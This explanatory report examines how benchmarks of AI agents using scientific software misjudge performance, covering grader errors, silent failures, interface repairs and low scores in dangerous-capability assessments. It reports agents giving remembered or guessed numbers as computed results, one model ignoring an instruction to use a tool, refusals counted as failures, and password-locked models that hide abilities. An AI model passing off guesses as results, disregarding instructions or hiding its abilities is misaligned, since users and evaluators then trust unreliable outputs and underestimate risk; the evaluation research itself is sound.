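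In another test, the agent used decoy files in two of the ten tasks. It included a file from an unrelated organism because the file's name had the same ending as the others, and it searched a database of viruses when the task was about bacteria. A grader that sees only file names could mark these steps complete.

Each fault was tried only once per task, and many were easier or harder to spot than real ones. The tests show that this agent could complete a pipeline on invalid data, but not how many of its ordinary runs were silently wrong. They also provide little evidence about Claude Opus 4.5, which had the perfect completion score but did not take these tests. Fa and colleagues conclude that completion can substantially overestimate reliability.

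A more recent benchmark scores an agent's paperwork separately from its numerical results. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result*, tested agents on 30 simulations of wind around buildings. Each task gave up to 60 points for the required files and records, and up to 40 for numbers that a separate program could recompute from the raw output and match to a reference. A basic agent got at least 60 points on 28 tasks but earned credit for its numbers on only six.

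Some of the other 24 results may have been correct, because a correct number gets no credit if the saved output is too incomplete to recompute it. Qu and colleagues' improved harness earned credit for its numbers on 17 tasks, but the average score rose only from 62.5 to 72.5. Points for files and records made up so much of the total that the average showed little of the improvement.

### Right numbers for the wrong reasons

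A grader that checks only the final number can also pass a wrong run by luck, for example when two mistakes cancel. If an agent's wrong reaction energies are spread evenly within 10 kcal/mol of the reference, and the grader accepts anything within 1 kcal/mol, one wrong answer in ten will pass. Checking several intermediate values as well makes this much less likely, unless the same mistake shifts them all by a small amount.

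Scoring an agent on the best of several attempts gives wrong answers more chances to pass. If an agent never solves a task but each wrong answer has a 20% chance of passing, at least one of five independent attempts will pass 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *ReplicationBench* that every model did much better on its best attempt than on average when reproducing astrophysics papers. They take this as a sign that the models can do many of the tasks but not reliably, which is reasonable only if few wrong answers pass.

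A faulty reference answer distorts scores more when it contains the mistake agents usually make. The grader then passes nearly every run that makes the mistake and fails nearly every valid one, so a and r are both close to 1 for that task. An agent that makes the mistake in 80% of its runs scores about 80%, while one that makes it in 40% scores about 40%. Checking the grader against labelled runs won't expose the problem if the labels come from the same reference.

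Comparing an agent's conclusions with its own results is also a weak check. In *SCIRIGOR* (2026), GPT-5.6 at low effort scored 97.9% for consistency between its claims and its results, but 47.2% for the accuracy of those results.

Sometimes an agent reports the right number without getting it from the software. Suppose an agent does valid work in 40% of runs and, in a quarter of the others, reports a published value from memory. It will score 55%, even though the grader judged every number correctly. To limit recall, Ye and colleagues removed the relevant values from the papers they gave to agents.

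Agents with internet access can also look up the answer. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that this inflates scores even on benchmarks that had no leaked answers when first built. BioAgent Bench allowed internet access, and some of its tasks came from public tutorials. Reading the transcripts would show whether an agent had found a worked solution. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) sensibly gives no credit for independent discovery when the agent had already read the fact in the source paper.

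Guessed answers can also raise a score. On Kumar and colleagues' easy molecular dynamics problems, an agent running on the open model Qwen3-Coder submitted an answer in 58% of runs but started a simulation in only 23%. Counting every submitted answer as a success would have given it a score of 58%, although only about 2% of its runs were correct.

### What an evaluation should report

A single pass rate can't distinguish these cases, so evaluators should publish how many runs with each outcome the grader passed and failed. In a small evaluation, experts can classify every run. In a large one, they can classify a random sample of each agent's passed and failed runs, and the evaluators can scale up the counts. The sample should include failed runs because r can't be estimated without them.

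The report should also give the harness, the effort setting and the number of attempts, since each can change the shares. Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates with confidence intervals, stating whether the score is corrected, and making a weaker claim if the grader is inaccurate, or is more accurate for some models than others.

The table below shows the format with invented numbers for one agent and 200 runs.

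| Outcome | Runs | Grader passed | Grader failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, including benign errors | 110 | 99 | 11 |
| Doubtful, with a specific warning | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Silently wrong | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| Number did not come from the software | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Loud failure | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| No answer, or out of time | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 119 | 81 |

The measured score is 59.5%, while 55% of the runs are valid. The false acceptance rate is 8 in 40, or 20%, and the false rejection rate is 11 in 110, or 10%.

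## How avoidable errors lower a measured score

An agent can fail a task because the model lacks the scientific skill, or because a wrapper returned a quarter of the data and the agent treated it as the full dataset. The result is wrong in both cases and the grader is right to fail it, but the score is misleading if someone reads it as a measurement of the model. This problem is different from false rejection.

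### What a score can stand for

Achieved performance is the share of valid runs in one evaluation, given its tools, instructions and limits. Attainable performance is what the same model could do if those were better. Practical performance is what a particular user would get with their own tools, budget and ability to notice a bad result.

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) treat the step from score to capability and the step from capability to real-world use as separate inferences, either of which can fail. A tight limit on computing can make either inference fail. The limit makes the score too low as a measure of what a model can do in general. The score is still accurate as a measure of how the model does under that limit, but it may not apply to a user with access to more computing.

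Evaluators can show that a model reached at least some level of performance, but they cannot measure the highest level it could reach. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models 5 to 30 million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt on five benchmarks, which is ten to a thousand times the usual limits. They call the results a lower bound. Scores on several benchmarks kept rising well past the usual limit, and a fixed budget can understate the performance of newer models more than that of older ones. They recommend reporting a curve of score against computing instead of a single number. On CompMat-Bench, where timeouts put Gemini 4 Carbon last, one more point on the curve would have changed the ranking.

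A model's practical performance can also be well below what it sometimes achieves. In Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), Claude models tried each of 99 questions about real biological data five times, with a free choice of tools. Human experts had solved 76 of the questions. Of the questions in this group that Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 86% in four or five attempts. For the 23 questions the experts had not solved, the share was 44%, and it solved another 44% only once or twice. These last two percentages are rough, since they are consistent with only nine solved questions. Someone who asks such a question once may have only a one-in-five chance of getting the right answer, and can't tell whether it is right without an answer key.

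### Why a small interface error can cost so much

Suppose an agent gets through the interface without an error with probability q, and then does the science correctly with probability u. Its score is

score = q × u

An agent with q = 0.3 and u = 0.8 scores 24%, and so does an agent with q = 0.8 and u = 0.3. A perfect interface would raise the first agent's score to 80% but the second's to only 30%. The final score is the product of q and u, so measuring it more precisely would not separate the two factors.

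One fault can reduce q to zero. If a wrapper returns energies in hartree without a label, and the model always reads them as kilocalories per mole, it will fail every task that uses the wrapper, however much quantum chemistry it knows. Smaller risks of misreading a tool's output also lower q because they add up over a long job.

Such errors are common in other fields too. Kirgis and colleagues cite agent benchmarks on which tool-use errors account for half or more of failed tasks. They also examined τ-Bench Airline, a simulated airline help desk, using the share of tasks that an agent completes in all five attempts. Errors and ambiguities in the tasks had caused this measure to understate frontier agents' performance by nearly 50%.

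### Counting viral sequences

NCBI Virus is a website where virologists search the main public collections of viral sequences. Many of its filters work only on the website. To get the same records, a program has to combine several interfaces, fetch results in batches of up to 1,000 and apply the missing filters itself.

Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, tested how well agents cope with this. Their benchmark, VirBench, has 120 queries about 40 pathogens, with a median of six filters per query, such as host, place and collection date. The agent must return the number of matching sequences, and its answer counts as correct only if it equals the number a person found on the website. The team, which included an Anthropic researcher, also wrote gget virus, a tool that reproduces the website's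 filtering and should return the same records for the same query and database. Each agent tried every query three times without the tool and three times with an instruction to use it.

| Agent | Accuracy without gget virus | Accuracy with gget virus |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni (running on Claude Sonnet 4) | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
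| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

The gap between the best and worst agents shrank from 74 points to under 10. Sonnet 4 could nearly always turn a virologist's request into the right search once it had a tool that could run the search. This is a modest skill, because the prompts spell out the filters, but someone who saw only the 16.9% in the first column might have concluded that Sonnet 4 lacked it.

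Without the tool, agents often counted too few sequences because a long download stopped partway, or too many because they applied a filter wrongly. Some failures were subtler. For example, three records matched a query for influenza sequences from Korea, but their location field was empty, their region was "Asia", and "Korea" appeared only in the name of the virus. An agent that filtered on the location field would report zero.

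With the tool available, most of the remaining errors came from the agents. They refiltered valid results incorrectly, read only part of a large file, or called the tool with incorrect parameters. In 25 runs, GPT-5.2-pro ignored the instruction to use the tool and used other interfaces. Only about four of its 360 runs failed, so at least 21 of those 25 must have been correct.

GPT-5.5 made few errors without the tool, but its count for a given query hardly ever changed between runs, so repeating a query would rarely have exposed a mistake. On one query, it found gget virus by itself in the third run, the only run in which its count was right.

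Both columns may be slightly too high because the grader compares only counts, so an agent that missed three sequences and wrongly included three others would pass. The first column is also dated, since none of these agents uses the newest models. Luebbert, a member of the team, expects that the benefit of such tools could soon approach zero as models learn to handle messy databases on their own.

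### An outbreak that seemed to start in April

One query was for nearly complete Ebola genomes from human patients in Africa, collected between 1 January and 20 June 2014. The website returns 266. Given the same prompt three times, Sonnet 4 returned 106, then 15, then 5. Luebbert describes what happened when colleagues used each set to estimate when the outbreak began.

The estimate relies on mutations, which viral genomes collect at a fairly steady rate, so the number of differences between two genomes indicates how long ago their lineages split. A program arranges all the genomes in a family tree and dates its root, the most recent ancestor they all share. That date depends on which genomes are in the tree, just as two sisters share a parent but the closest ancestor they share with a cousin is a grandparent.

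With the 266 sequences from the website, the estimated root date was January 2014, in line with earlier research. The two smallest sets were visibly incomplete, and one of them gave an obviously wrong date of 1922. The set of 106 gave a date that looked plausible, April 2014, but the set had no sequences from Guinea, where the outbreak began. Without that branch, the remaining genomes had a more recent common ancestor, so the outbreak appeared to have begun about three months later than it did.

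The damage came mainly from losing a whole country at once, not from the size of the set. A faulty filter or an interrupted download can easily cause such a loss, but random selection rarely would. If 20 of the 266 sequences had come from Guinea, a random selection of 106 would have missed all of them less than once in 20,000 times. Counting the sequences by country would have revealed the gap. Remembering that Guinea had reported the outbreak in March 2014 would also have revealed it, but in a new outbreak there may be no such date to compare with.

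Sonnet 4 scored zero out of three on this query. That is the right score for what it achieved, but it is poor evidence of what the model knows about Ebola or family trees.

### Tools can help overall and still be misused

Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for chemistry in Crucible, running all 14 models a second time with tool calls disabled. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 with tools and 0.239 without them, and every model scored at least 0.15 higher with tools.

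A small part of this gain comes from two groups of tasks on which an agent without tools can earn little or nothing. In one group the agent gets no credit for reaction conditions it hasn't tested, and in the other the grader checks files from a simulation. For GLM-5.3 these groups contribute at most about 0.03 of the 0.306 gain, so most of the improvement must come from other tasks.

The gain doesn't conflict with the many misuses described earlier, because it is a difference between two numbers:

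net gain = tasks that tools turned from wrong to right − tasks that tools turned from right to wrong

GLM-5.3 answered about 24 of every 100 tasks correctly without tools and 55 with them. Tools could have corrected 31 wrong answers and made no right answers wrong, or corrected 40 and made nine wrong. Either way, 45 answers are still wrong. Without tools, the wrong answers were guesses or came from memory, but with tools, some come from calculations that used the wrong basis set or spin state. Replacing a wrong guess with a wrong calculation doesn't change the score, but a user has more reason to believe the calculation.

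Liu and colleagues also found that models that scored higher with tools generally gained more from them, partly because the scores without tools were close together. Still, a model's skill with software doesn't simply track its ability without tools. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the lowest score without tools, 0.129, but gained 0.275. Nemotron-3.5-Lightning started slightly higher and gained only 0.154.

### Repairing one feature at a time

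Replacing the whole harness is a crude way to look for avoidable errors. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared two companies' coding harnesses with METR's own simpler ones. It measured how long a task Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 could complete, based on the time a person would need. Neither company's harness seemed to do better than METR's. That could mean that the simpler harnesses weren't holding the models back, or that all the harnesses had the same weakness.

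Researchers can learn more by changing one feature of the interface, rerunning the same tasks with the same model, prompt and budget, and attributing any difference in score to that feature. Four repairs follow from the errors in earlier sections.

| Repair | Original interface | Repaired interface |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit units | Returns "−230.148" | Returns "−230.148 hartree" |
| Required arguments | Falls back on a default strand setting | Rejects the call until the agent chooses a setting |
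| Structured errors | Returns a page of program output | Returns what failed, where, and whether any result is usable |
| Complete-result flag | Returns 1,000 records | Returns 1,000 records, marked as part of 4,000 |

The tasks should include some that the agent already passes, because a repair can also make it fail those. Longer documentation might help just by drawing attention to the tool, so one version of the documentation should have reworded text but no new information.

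Suppose the evaluator runs 40 tasks five times with each version and gets the following invented results.

| Version | Valid | Silently wrong | Loud failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 110 | 30 |
| Explicit units | 90 | 80 | 30 |
| Required arguments | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Structured errors | 66 | 114 | 20 |
| Complete-result flag | 84 | 86 | 30 |
| All four repairs | 150 | 38 | 12 |

If the 200 runs were independent, a difference of up to about 18 valid runs between two versions could be due to chance. Runs of the same task aren't independent, so this figure is only a guide. The repairs to the units and the flag clearly affected the score, but the other two might not have.

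The score understates the benefit of the required arguments, though. They cut silent errors from 110 to 70, which is a large improvement for users, but many of the runs that no longer have silent errors now fail visibly instead of succeeding.

The four repairs gain 70 runs in total when tested separately, but 90 when applied together. Some runs contain two errors, such as a missing unit and a cut-off list, and become valid only when the evaluator repairs both. Testing each repair alone misses these runs, so it is worth also removing one repair at a time from the complete set, which would find them but would count each one towards both repairs.

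The 50 runs that still fail are the most likely to reflect missing scientific skill, although some may be caused by interface errors that nobody has thought of. Crucible includes an example of a failure that none of these repairs would fix. GLM-5.3 was asked to predict the yield of a reaction. It considered whether an additive might disable the palladium catalyst, but dismissed the idea as speculative and predicted 80%, when the measured yield was 0.5%.

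This way of sorting failures is close to the one in METR's (2024) guidelines for elicitation, the effort to get a model to show the most it can do. METR calls a failure spurious if it has an easy fix that works for nearly every task, real if it has no obvious fix, and a tradeoff if a fix helps on some tasks but may hurt on others. Telling the agent how the tools work is an easy fix, because an evaluator can put that information in every prompt. By this standard, an evaluator may tell the agent that energies are in hartree, but not that a particular ion needs diffuse functions, because that fact helps with only one task.

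METR allows evaluators to fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. For scientific software, the last option is too generous. A run that failed on a unit might have failed later on the chemistry, and counting it as a success assumes that u is 1. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* acknowledges that the result is too high if evaluators treat real failures as spurious, and too low if they overlook limits that were easy to fix. METR also described its categories as informed guesses that it had not tested experimentally. They are still used because little better is available, and a best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), a network of national AI institutes, still refers readers to METR's example protocol for evaluating agents.

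### When the tool does the work

An obvious objection is that the repaired tool may be doing the task for the agent, and VirBench is open to it. Nasri and colleagues took their reference counts from the website and built gget virus to reproduce the website's filtering, so an agent that calls it correctly is almost certain to get the right count. They also revised the documentation several times to make it easier for agents to use. If they judged those revisions on the same 120 queries, the scores with the tool are somewhat inflated. In the extreme case, a tool that accepted the task description and returned the answer would raise every model's score to 100%, and the scores would no longer measure anything about the models.

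The person who produced the reference counts had access to the website, which does the same filtering as gget virus. Agents without gget virus had a harder job than that person, so giving them the tool makes the comparison fairer.

I would not want to push that reply too far, and the Korean influenza query shows why.

Deciding that a virus named "A/Korea/426/1968" came from Korea takes some knowledge of how virologists name influenza strains. The tool makes that decision for the agent, so part of the gain comes from the tool's built-in expertise rather than from a cleaner interface. The four repairs in the experiment above supply less expertise. A unit label or a completeness flag reports a fact, and a required argument leaves the choice to the agent. A structured error that only names the faulty input also leaves the choice to the agent, but one that recommends a value makes part of the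 decision for it.

The evaluator should therefore report both scores and list the decisions that the repaired tool makes. The score with the original interface is what a user can expect from the databases today, while the score with the repaired interface shows whether the model can do the rest of the job. Running the tool without an agent, as Nasri and colleagues also did, helps separate the tool's errors from the agent's.

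### Low scores as reassurance

The difference between achieved and attainable performance matters most when the capability is dangerous, because a government that underestimates an agent may conclude that a safeguard is unnecessary. A drug company that makes the same mistake loses some useful work.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) did an assessment of this kind for the research organisation RAND in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*. They tested whether seven frontier models could choose suitable biological software for a given purpose, then used case studies to see whether agents could operate such software. When agents failed in the case studies, it was often because they mishandled data or made mistakes in working autonomously. The closed models also often refused, or a content filter stopped them.

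Refusals and data-handling errors do not show that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. A refusal protects the public only if the safeguard holds, and METR classes ethical refusals as spurious because a little further training is likely to remove them. A data-handling error may disappear when someone publishes a better wrapper. On VirBench's ordinary retrieval queries, a free tool raised Sonnet 4's score from 17% to 93% without any change to the model. An assessment based on the 17% figure would have been out of date as soon as the tool appeared.

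A pass rate doesn't show these causes, so evaluators have to look for them in the transcripts. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute did this for 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy filter in 30%. If all the blocked attempts failed, the second agent could have scored at most 70%. Two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call every turn.

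Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, advise checking for problems in the environment before drawing conclusions about the model. A text search can find standard messages such as "command not found", but it is much less reliable for refusals, which models phrase in many ways. It would also miss most silent errors because they leave no message to search for, which is a good reason to run the repair experiment as well as read transcripts.

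A high score after a lot of elicitation can overstate what less skilled or less well-resourced users could do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious users differ in their expertise, their computing resources and their skill at getting the most out of a model. McFadyen and colleagues argue that results at high budgets are informative about well-resourced actors, and results at low budgets about everyone else. Silent errors widen the gap between experts and novices, because an expert may notice a wrong result and try again, while a novice is more likely to build on it. An assessment of what novices could do should therefore include people or agents without expert help and count undetected errors as failures.

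For the upper end, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally to have another team try to find one. It also treats a low success rate on relatively easy tasks as a sign of poor elicitation. Evaluators who see this pattern in scientific software should check the wrappers.

Evaluators can also test their own procedure. METR suggests checking whether it can recover the hidden ability of a "password-locked" model, which has been trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. For scientific software, evaluators could take an interface that an agent uses well, secretly remove the units or the completeness flag, and give the resulting low score to the team that will do the real assessment. If the team attributes the low score to the model, the low scores it reports on dangerous tasks deserve little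 trust.
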